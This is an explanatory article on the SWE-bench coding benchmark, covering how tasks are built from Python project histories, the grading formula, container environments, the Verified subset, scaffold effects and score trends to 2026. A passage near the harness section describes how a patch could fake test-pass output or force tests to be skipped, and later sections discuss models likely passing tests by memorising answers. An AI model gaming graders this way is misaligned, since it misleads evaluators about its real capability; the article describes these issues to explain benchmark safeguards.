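# SWE-bench: how tests from real software projects became the model for agent benchmarks, and what the scores say about usefulness

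## What is SWE-bench, and why was it made?

SWE-bench, short for "software engineering benchmark", is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for testing AI systems that write software. A team of seven researchers released it in October 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from the histories of 12 popular software projects written in Python. Each task consists of a problem someone reported in one of those projects and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The AI system has to change the code to fix the problem. The benchmark then runs tests that the system has no access to. The main score, called the resolve rate, is the share of tasks in which every required test passes.

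### A bug and its repair

Django, a free toolkit for building websites in Python, includes a username checker that should allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that it also accepted names ending in an invisible line break. The checker compares each name with a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, which programmers read as "end of the text". Few people know that in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break.

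A report like this is called an issue. GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, defines issues as "suggested improvements, tasks or questions related to the repository". The repository is the project's stored code and the history of every change to it. Anyone can file an issue on a public project. Django keeps its reports on a separate tracker, but they serve the same purpose.

Another contributor, Ryan Schave, took on the repair, which meant replacing the dollar sign in two places with `\Z`, a symbol that matches only at the very end of the text. Programmers record such a change as a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, in this case two of each. On GitHub, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. The maintainers, who have authority over that code, review the proposal, may ask for changes, and merge it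 into the main version if they approve. Django's later source code has `\Z` in both places.

A pull request that fixes a bug often includes a unit test, a few lines of code that call one small part of the program with a known input and check the result. For the username bug, a test can check that the program rejects a name ending in a line break. The test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, and SWE-bench uses that difference for grading. The username bug is one of its tasks, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the fix in full.

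An AI system could take Schave's place. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when it works in a loop, taking an action, getting the result and using it to choose the next action. An agent fixing this bug might search for the file that contains the checker, try a name with a line break, edit the pattern and try the name again. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the output to the model.

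### Grading code by running it

When SWE-bench came out, the standard test for code-writing models was HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it alongside Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems. In each, the model gets the opening line of a function (a named piece of code that takes input and returns a result) and a short description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. In one problem, the function has to take a list of numbers and return the list with every number increased by one. Others are harder, though Chen and colleagues compare some to simple job-interview questions. Each problem has 7.7 unit tests on average, and an answer has to pass all of them.

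Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model family it was based on, solved none. When it had 100 attempts per problem and only one had to pass, Codex solved 70.2%. Chen and colleagues reported such figures as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c answers that passed, computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and averaged the results over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. SWE-bench scores are normally pass@1, one attempt per task.

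Other benchmarks from the same year had a similar form. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) describes MBPP as a set of 974 problems for entry-level Python programmers. APPS has 10,000 problems, and most of its test problems require a complete small program. In all of these benchmarks, each problem fits on a page that contains everything needed to solve it.

HumanEval's lasting contribution was its argument for judging generated programs by running them. Researchers had mostly scored programs by their resemblance to a model answer, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of words. In the Django bug, the faulty line and the repaired line differ by one symbol, so a system that changed nothing would score close to full marks, while a correct fix that left the pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks would score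 poorly. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They also pointed out that developers rely on tests to decide whether to accept new code.

A second language model could instead read the code and judge it. This takes less work, since nobody has to set up a working copy of the software for every answer. Most of the evidence on such judges is more recent than SWE-bench, so it could not have influenced the benchmark's design, but it mostly supports the choice to use tests. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested judges on 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers, without running any code, and every judge in its comparison on code generation was substantially less accurate than on earlier and easier collections. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews the research so far and calls the approach "promising but fragile", because verdicts shift with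 the choice of judge, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt. Tests are better suited to a benchmark used mainly to compare models from rival companies, because in a stable setup they give the same result for the same patch, whoever wrote it.

Tests only check what somebody thought to check, though. Several months before SWE-bench appeared, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval and ran the models again in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Almost every score fell, because some answers that had counted as correct were wrong.

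### Hard to solve, easy to check

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues wrote in *SWE-bench* that they made the benchmark because "we lack benchmarks that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate". They said that coding benchmarks at the time had only self-contained problems that could be solved in a few dozen lines of code.

The two properties rarely occur together. Problems that are quick to mark, like arithmetic or multiple choice, tend to be narrow, while open-ended work such as a legal brief takes one expert to write and another to assess. Bug fixing in established projects is an exception because the people who fixed the bugs also wrote tests. Those tests capture expert judgement about what counts as fixed, and a computer can run them thousands of times cheaply.

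The tasks are also difficult. An issue is usually a few paragraphs from a user who may not know where the fault lies, and the repository can contain thousands of files. Whoever fixes it has to find the right place, work out how the surrounding code depends on it, and make the change without breaking anything else. The human fixes in SWE-bench change an average of three functions across 1.7 files, so the username bug, which required changing only two lines, is among the easier tasks.

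### The first results

The models of 2023 did very badly. A whole repository was far too long for them to read at once, so the researchers tried two ways of selecting which files to give them.

In one setting, a standard search formula called BM25 ranked the files by the words they shared with the issue, giving more weight to rare words. The top files went into the prompt along with the issue, and the model had to reply with a patch. It could not look at other files, run the program or try again. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of 2,294. SWE-bench's website still gives that percentage as the baseline.

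The researchers called their other setting "oracle" retrieval. Here the model received exactly those files that the real fix had edited. No user could supply this in practice, since it requires knowing where the answer is, but it separates the difficulty of finding the right place from the difficulty of repairing it. Claude 2 went up to 4.8%. Search was costing it more than half of its possible successes, then, and yet with the search done for it the model still failed on about 95 tasks in every 100. (The files that a fix edits are not always all the files one needs to read to understand the fault, so part of the remaining failure may also come from missing information.)

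Claude 2's patches that were in a usable format averaged 19.6 lines, against 44.1 for the human fixes to the same issues. Models had trouble with the patch format, but when Claude 2 was asked to write out whole files instead, its score in the oracle setting dropped to 2.2%. In a case from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, a model that the researchers had trained themselves found the right function but rewrote it as if a certain user setting were always on. Someone skimming the patch might well have accepted it, but it failed one of the project's tests, which ran the function with the setting off.

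### Letting the model explore

None of these models could look around the repository, which is the first thing a programmer would do. On 2 April 2024, according to the news list on SWE-bench's code page, members of the same team released SWE-agent, a scaffold that let a model explore and edit the repository. With GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, it resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. The best earlier result was 3.8%, from a newer Claude model that was given files selected by a search.

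*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a language model needs an interface designed for it, much as people work better in a good code editor than at a bare command line. Its agent has commands to search for a file name or a phrase, and a search that finds more than 50 matches returns only a suggestion to be more specific. A viewer shows at most 100 lines of a file at once. An edit command replaces a chosen range of lines and displays the result. If the edit would introduce certain basic errors, such as broken syntax, the scaffold discards it and has the model try again. The scaffold also collapses each output more than five steps old into a single line to save space in the prompt.

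In the paper's tests on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler bug fixes, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of the tasks when it was given files selected by search and allowed one reply. It resolved 11% with an ordinary Linux command line and 18% with SWE-agent's commands, so a little over half of the improvement came from letting the model act at all, and the rest came from better tools. Some tools made the results worse. With a search command that stepped through matches one by one, as a human's editor does, the agent resolved 12%, compared with 15.7% with no special search command, because it tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or room in its prompt. Acting also cost more money. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo cost $1.59 per resolved task as an agent, compared with $0.13 for the single reply.

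These comparisons all used the same model, so a SWE-bench score reflects the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports an even wider range for GPT-4 on the Lite subset, from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

### From release to withdrawal

SWE-bench came out in October 2023, and SWE-agent followed in April 2024. On 13 August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, 500 of the benchmark's tasks that had passed review by human programmers. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. On 23 February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified results, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 successor with 1,865 larger tasks. The top score on Pro's public tasks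 rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted that OpenAI named no replacement.

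## How does a project's history become a graded task?

Jimenez and colleagues built a pipeline that searched the histories of 12 Python projects for repairs that had come with tests, and turned each one into a task. They started with 93,139 pull requests and kept 2,294, or about 2.5%, so the benchmark covers only the kinds of programming that passed their filters.

### Three rounds of selection

In the first stage, the researchers chose 12 projects and collected all their pull requests. The projects came from the 100 most downloaded Python packages in August 2023, and their licences had to allow free use. The researchers wanted popular projects because these tend to have clear rules for contributors and plenty of tests. The number of pull requests per project ranged from 1,004 in seaborn, a library for statistical charts, to 16,914 in Django.

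In the second stage, the pipeline checked each pull request's record without running any code. It kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path. To identify resolved issues, the pipeline searched the title, description and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to each saved change) for phrases such as "fixes #24". These checks left 11,407 candidates, about 12% of the starting number.

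The third stage ran the code. For each candidate, the pipeline installed the project as it stood before the fix, added the pull request's tests and ran them. Then it added the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. The pipeline kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran, and at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. Such a test is called a fail-to-pass test.

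Another check in this stage looked for tests that depend on a specific name. Suppose a pull request adds a new function and a test that calls it. An AI system could write an equally good function, call it something else, and fail. On the old code, such a test stops with an error because the function does not exist yet, so Jimenez and colleagues removed every candidate whose first run produced one of two Python errors that usually mean a missing name. After all the checks, 2,294 tasks remained, a fifth of the candidates.

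### What the filters leave out

The merge condition removes proposals that maintainers rejected or contributors abandoned. Requiring a linked issue removes work that nobody had first reported as a problem, which probably includes a lot of routine maintenance. Requiring a change to a test file removes most documentation edits and any fix that nobody wrote a test for, perhaps because the bug was visual. When the same researchers collected training data from 37 other projects, they dropped the test requirement and got 19,000 examples.

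Running the code also removes changes that reorganise a program without altering what it does, because the tests pass both before and after, leaving no fail-to-pass test. The check on names removes many new features, and work on some old versions is lost because they no longer install. Most of the remaining tasks change how existing functions behave, which usually means fixing a bug. The labels that projects had put on the issues roughly support this, with 442 for bugs and 39 for things that used to work, against 167 for new features. The other 1,641 are labels like "help wanted" or the name of a component.

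The filters also changed the balance between projects. Django supplied 18% of the pull requests and 37% of the final tasks. Matplotlib, a plotting library, had almost as many pull requests but supplied only 8% of the tasks. This matters for the score because every task counts equally and some projects are harder than others. In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved 6.2% of the Django tasks but only 1.9% of those from SymPy, a program for algebra. Django's reference patches are also shorter than average, at 18.5 changed lines. (A reference patch is the human fix that the project merged.)

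### What the system gets to see

For each task, a system gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the pull request. If the pull request fixed several issues, the pipeline joins their texts. Jimenez and colleagues keep their own copies of the repositories, so a task still works if a project later deletes part of its history. In 32% of the matplotlib tasks, but only 2% of tasks overall, the issue contains pictures, which a text-only model cannot use.

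The pipeline splits the pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a test-related word in their path become the test patch, and all other changes become the reference patch. Both stay hidden from the system, as do separate lists of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, so they can catch new breakage. Each task also includes comments made before work on the fix began, but the researchers left these out of their experiments because they often contain suggestions for the repair. The remaining fields record details such as the date and the project's version number.

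"Hidden" means only that the agent does not get the new or changed tests, or the lists of which tests will count. It can run the project's older tests, which are in the repository, as often as it likes. Anyone can download all of this material, including the reference patch, which the SWE-bench documentation lists with the warning "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". A model may therefore have seen the answer in training, as OpenAI later found with the Django fix described below.

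The tasks vary enormously in size, so the averages that people usually quote are well above the typical case:

| | Mean | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the issue | 195 | 140 | 4,477 |
| Lines of code in the repository, without tests | 438,000 | about 400,000 | 886,000 |
| Lines added or removed by the reference patch | 32.8 | about 15 | 5,888 |
| Files edited by the reference patch | 1.7 | 1 | 31 |
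| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 1 | 1,633 |

Tasks also have a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests. As the last row of the table shows, 60% of tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, so the benchmark uses a single test to check whether the system fixed the problem.

### The grading rule

To grade an answer, the evaluation software (called the harness) resets the repository to its old state, installs the project, and applies the test patch and then the system's patch. If the system's patch fails to apply, the harness tries once to repair its formatting. Of the 1,455 Claude 2 patches that applied when the model had the right files, 369 needed this repair. Once the patch is applied, the harness runs the tests and reads the results from the output.

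For one task, let a be 1 if the patch applies and 0 if it does not. Number the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests from 1 to m, and let x₁ be 1 if the first test passes and 0 if it fails, and so on. The result for the task is

r = a × x₁ × x₂ × … × xₘ

and the resolve rate over N tasks is the mean of these results:

resolve rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the whole product 0. A required test that is missing from the output also counts as a failure. The code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* labels a patch a partial success if it passes some of the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing, but such a patch still adds nothing to the score.

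A system that nearly succeeds gets the same 0 as one that submits an empty patch. This is harsh, but giving credit for the share of tests passed would be much worse. On a task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, the median figures, a system that changed nothing would pass 51 of the 52 tests and score 98%.

The pass-to-pass tests are a limited safeguard, however, because the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, not the project's whole test suite. If a patch fixes the bug but breaks another part of the program, the task still counts as resolved when the tests for that part are in a file the pull request didn't change.

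According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the harness reports separately how many failures look like faults in the testing environment, such as a web browser that never started, but still counts those tasks in the total N. A technical fault on the tester's side therefore lowers the system's score just as a wrong patch would.

### One task from start to finish

The username bug from the previous section has the identifier django__django-11099, after the project and pull request number. Grosse's report explains the cause and proposes a new pattern, so a system that reads it already has most of the answer. The repository is Django as it stood in March 2019.

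Django has two username checkers, one for plain English letters (ASCII) and one for letters from any alphabet (Unicode). Both used the same faulty pattern. The reference patch makes this change in each of them:

```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Grosse had also suggested changing the start of the pattern from `^` to `\A`. During review, somebody pointed out that no test covered a line break at the start of a name. A contributor then found that the two symbols do the same thing in this pattern and put `^` back.

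The test patch adds a username ending in a line break to the lists of names that each checker must reject, but it creates no new tests. The two existing tests now fail on the old code, because it accepts the added name, and pass again once the fix is applied.

Besides these tests, the fail-to-pass list in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a third entry with no obvious connection to usernames. It tests the help text for a checker that rejects passwords too similar to the user's other details. The test file imports that checker from Django's password code, as an older copy, Debian's *test_validators.py*, shows, while the reference patch edits only the file with the username checkers. The likeliest explanation is a glitch when the pipeline ran the tests the first time or read their results, though the dataset includes no explanation. The contents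 of the pass-to-pass list depend mostly on which tests happen to share a file with the username tests, so the list begins with four tests of password rules.

Now suppose a system corrects the ASCII checker and overlooks the Unicode one. The results would look like this:

| | Old code | Reference patch | Only the ASCII checker fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII username test | fails | passes | passes |
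| Unicode username test | fails | passes | fails |
| Password help-text test | fails, according to the dataset | passes | should pass |
| Pass-to-pass tests | pass | pass | pass |
| Result for the task | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The harness would label the half-finished fix a partial success and give it 0.

A system does not have to match the human fix, though. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent's attempt at this bug. The agent found the right file, saw that both checkers had the same fault, and used Grosse's original suggestion, with `\A` at the start and `\Z` at the end. It wrote two scripts to test the change, but neither ran because the agent had not set up Django's configuration. It then wrote a third that tested the patterns on their own, and submitted the patch without running Django's existing tests. Its patterns accept exactly the same usernames as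 the reference patch, so the username tests give the same results for both.

### Keeping old software running

All of this requires running Django as it was in 2019, with the versions of other packages it relied on at the time. If one of those packages has since renamed a function, using the newer version may make a test fail even when the patch is correct, and the harness would count the patch as a failure. Each task therefore needs an environment with the right old versions of Python and every package the project uses.

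At first the researchers built these environments with conda, a tool that keeps separate sets of packages on one computer. They made one by hand for each release of each project, using the project's instructions to find out what it needed. An environment for every task would have been more reliable but far more work, and a single one for each project would not have suited its older versions. The username task therefore shares its environment with other tasks from Django 3.0.

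This did not work well once other people tried to use it. According to an early report listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, pass-to-pass tests were failing on the original program, before anyone had changed it. By the formula above, a patch could succeed on such a task only if it also happened to repair the environment. In April and May 2024, users reported in SWE-bench's *Issues* that environments disappeared during installation, old versions of Python would not run, and evaluations stopped partway through. The SWE-bench changelog has a warning not to use several versions of the software from 31 March 2024, because some configurations needed checking again.

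The team made repairs in two rounds. In April 2024 it specified exact package versions, so that the same instructions would no longer install different software on different days. That helped, but results still varied with the type of computer and the user's settings. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that the team had expected conda to be enough and that the setup was, in hindsight, "underspecified".

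The second round, on 27 June 2024, moved everything into containers, using a program called Docker. A container is an isolated space on a computer with its own system files and packages, started from a stored template called an image. Two people who use the same image get the same software, whatever else is on their machines. The new harness builds its images in layers. A base image has what every task needs, about 60 more have the combinations of Python and packages that groups of tasks share, and the last layer adds the code for one task. An agent can also work inside the container, so it develops its fix in the same environment where the harness will test it.

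With this setup, the reference patch passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks. Even a correct patch could fail on the other five, so the highest score anyone could expect was effectively 99.78%. Because faults of this kind mostly make good patches fail, any effect they had on scores from before the repairs was probably to make them too low.

Storing all the container images takes about 2,000 gigabytes, but containers made evaluation much quicker to repeat. On a 16-core computer, the harness could grade the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite in about half an hour, or in under 15 minutes with all the images saved. Epoch AI, a research institute, says the All Hands team had originally needed "several days" to run the same 300 tasks, although that may include the time its agent spent working on them.

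Even in a stable environment, a patch could interfere with its own grading, because its code runs alongside the tests and could in principle print a line saying that a test had passed. SWE-bench's current code therefore compares the printed results with the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and rejects the run if the exit code indicates failure but the output contains no failed test. Another check handles patches that cause the fail-to-pass tests to be skipped. According to a comment in the code, a patch that caused all of them to be skipped would otherwise count as fully resolved.

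### Why trust the project's tests?

The design rests on the assumption that a project's own tests define a correct fix. In its description of the benchmark, OpenAI wrote that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue".

There is a good case for grading with a project's own tests. The people who wrote them knew the project and had no stake in how any AI system would score, and maintainers accepted the tests together with the fix.

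The contributors usually wrote a test with one particular fix in mind, to catch the bug if it ever came back. For that purpose, a test can depend on a detail of the fix that the issue never mentioned without causing problems, but a correct fix by someone else may fail the same test. The check on names removes the most obvious cases, but others remain. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a Django task whose test requires the number 255, although the text "255" would produce the same web page.

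Code can also pass the tests even if a maintainer would want to change it. Jimenez and colleagues warned in their original paper that running tests alone was not enough, because the models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than the human version. In one of their examples, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a tool crashed when its input was true and false values. The library already had a function that could convert these values to numbers, and the human fix used it. Claude 2 instead wrote a new conversion function and added it to the tool. Its patch passed all the required tests, so it received the same score of 1 as the human fix.

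## What does a score on SWE-bench Verified measure?

A score on SWE-bench Verified is the percentage of 500 tasks, mostly small bug fixes in well-known Python projects, that a model resolves with a particular scaffold. Human reviewers screened the tasks in 2024, mainly to keep good patches from failing for unfair reasons. The benchmark can separate strong systems from weak ones, but the best systems' scores are now too close to rank them.

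### The 2024 review

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, counts unsupervised software engineering towards a "medium" level of risk. A benchmark that made models look weaker than they were could lead OpenAI to miss that level, so the company had reason to check SWE-bench. In its own testing, it had found tasks that seemed hard or impossible to solve however good the model was.

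One of these came from scikit-learn. A user reported that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" Nobody could tell from the report whether to make the option work or remove it. The project decided to phase it out, and its test requires a warning with the exact wording, including two version numbers, that contributors had settled on while discussing the pull request. A system given only the issue has almost no chance of producing that warning.

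OpenAI and the SWE-bench team recruited 93 developers with Python experience to look for such problems. They reviewed 1,699 tasks picked at random from the 2,294, leaving the other 595 unchecked. Before starting, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

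Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. A rating of 0 or 1 meant minor problems or none, while a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. The reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need for the fix, and could describe any other serious problem.

OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave a rating of 2 or more on either question or reported another major problem. Reviewers objected to the issue in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and 68.3% of tasks failed the review overall. Of the 540 or so that passed, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

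A rule this strict also removes good tasks. If each reviewer had a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a sound task, independently of the others, the review would lose 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound tasks. OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous" and accepted this in exchange for more confidence in what was left. Its results for GPT-4o, one of its own models, give a rough idea of what the review threw out. With a scaffold called Agentless, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. If the 500 tasks are typical of the 31.7% that passed, its resolve rate x on the rejected tasks follows from

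0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × x = 16

which gives about 8%. The rejected tasks were much harder for the model, then, but some of them were clearly solvable.

Part of the jump from 16% to 33.2% came from an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers expected 77.8% of the original tasks to take less than an hour, compared with over 90% of those in Verified. But when OpenAI averaged results over several scaffolds, scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which would not have happened if the review had only changed the mix.

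The reviewers did not rate whether the tests accept wrong patches, although they could mention this in their comments. The verification therefore mostly protects against scores that are too low, and when OpenAI audited the tasks again in 2026, it found that even this protection was incomplete.

### What the 500 tasks contain

Most of the tasks are short. The reviewers' time estimates line up well with the amount of code in the reference patches, as Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found:

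| Estimated time for the fix | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 (39%) | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 (52%) | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 (8%) | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 (under 1%) | – |

The estimates assume a developer who can work out the solution, and they are probably too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes but took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks is a very small sample, and Brand and Denain point out that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the projects. Someone new to Django may spend most of an hour finding two lines that a regular contributor could find immediately. Still, the table is more reliable for comparing the sizes of tasks than for estimating how many hours of work a model can replace.

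Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, up from 37% in the original benchmark, so a system that solved every Django task and no others would score almost 50%. The five projects with the most tasks account for more than 80% of the total, and the five with the fewest account for about 8%.

Of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are reorganisations of code (presumably ones that also changed some behaviour). Half the tasks date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest date from about 2013.

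Some issues also contain a proposed fix, as the username report did. Other researchers have called this a leak of the solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask users to suggest a fix when they report a bug, and a maintainer would have the same hint. Their view seems right for a benchmark meant to resemble bug fixing. But a resolved task is then sometimes evidence that the model can check and apply a suggestion, which is easier than finding the cause of a bug.

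The reviewers removed vague issues because they would have been unfair test questions. But developers often get vague requests, and a good part of their job is finding out what the other person wants. Making the grading fairer therefore left less of that work in the benchmark.

### How much of the score belongs to the scaffold?

Scores on Verified depend heavily on the scaffold, as they did in the early SWE-agent experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o resolved 23% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 57.6% for a version of its R1 model using Agentless, but Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call those tools correctly, which ended the attempt. They suspect that companies tune their models for particular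 scaffolds.

Scaffolds can also raise a score by using more computing. Some produce several patches for each task and submit the one that looks best. SWE-bench's public leaderboard includes such systems alongside simple agents that make one attempt, and has a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing the models themselves.

The broadest measurement so far is in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard with published results for each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and resolved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points. For the typical model with at least two scaffolds, the range was 15.6 points. Across models using the same scaffold, the typical range was 12 points.

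These figures do not isolate the effect of the scaffold, because different teams made the entries at different times and with different amounts of effort. One team entered nominally the same scaffold with the same model three times, and resolved 198, 277 and then 314 tasks. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for the scaffold either, because Agentless did better than that team's scaffold with one of two models and worse with the other.

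A cleaner comparison from February 2026 suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less for some recent models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, part of a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for the same models in three scaffolds. They include mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines with which SWE-bench's creators reached 65% in July 2025, and OpenHands, a larger open-source scaffold.

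| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest gap between scaffolds, at 7.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changes. The 29.8-point difference on the leaderboard is larger partly because the leaderboard includes early and weak scaffolds, whereas these three are all well developed. The choice of scaffold can still reverse a ranking. Sonnet 4.5 scores 5.4 points above Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent but 2.7 points below it in mini-SWE-agent.

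Scores also depend on the computing environment and the limits set for each task. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed its scaffold, its environments and the amount of text a model may use on each task, then retested key models. According to the change log for its *SWE-bench Verified* results, performance improved "significantly", and the main graph now shows only scores from after the change. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

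Evidence from a related benchmark supports this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, as "very timeout- and resource-sensitive", meaning that an agent could fail because it ran out of time or memory. The newest version has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory.

### From 33% to 96%

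The best reported scores rose quickly at first, slowed down for about half a year, and then jumped:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a custom scaffold | 70.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best score at the time | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
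| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% |

Companies reported most of these figures themselves, using their own scaffolds and settings, so the increases from row to row do not come only from better models.

Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* reports the model's 80.9% as a record, and it was still the best score three months later. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 with 80.8% and 80.6%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. By then, OpenAI was asking whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, and that question led it to stop reporting the score.

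The plateau ended within two months, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 then reported 96.0% for that model. Both scores are averages over five runs. At 96%, a model fails only about 20 tasks per run, yet OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in about 82 tasks. Models must therefore be passing many tests that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the project's contributors did.

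Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Scores have now reached that level, and the main reason to hesitate over that conclusion is that models may be remembering solutions. Anthropic itself has lost interest in the score. It reported Opus 5's 96.0% in the text but not in the summary table, and its September report on Fable 5.1 covered three other versions of SWE-bench but not Verified.

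### Can the leaderboard still rank the best systems?

Suppose the 500 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. A system that can resolve 80% of the pool will not resolve exactly 400 of the 500, because some samples happen to suit it better than others. The usual size of this error, called the standard error, for a resolve rate p on n tasks is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

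or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 3.5 points either way, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. At 96% the margin shrinks to about 1.7 points. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic does, evens out a model's luck from one attempt to the next, but it cannot reduce this error because every run uses the same 500 tasks. The 0.1 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 correspond to half a task.

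Two systems that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest, because an unusually easy task is easy for both. Liu and colleagues therefore used McNemar's test, which excludes tasks that both systems resolve or both fail. For tasks that only one system resolves, it calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if either system were equally likely to be the one that succeeded. A difference counts as detectable if that probability is under 5%.

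The two leading entries in their data each resolved 396 tasks, or 79.2%. (The data covers entries from 2023 to 2025, so it excludes the higher scores that Anthropic reported in 2026.) Both resolved the same 378 tasks and failed the same 86, and each resolved a different 18 of the other 36. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks, but the typical lead was only one task. With that many disagreements, one system needs a lead of more than 15 tasks, about 3 percentage points, for the test to detect a difference.

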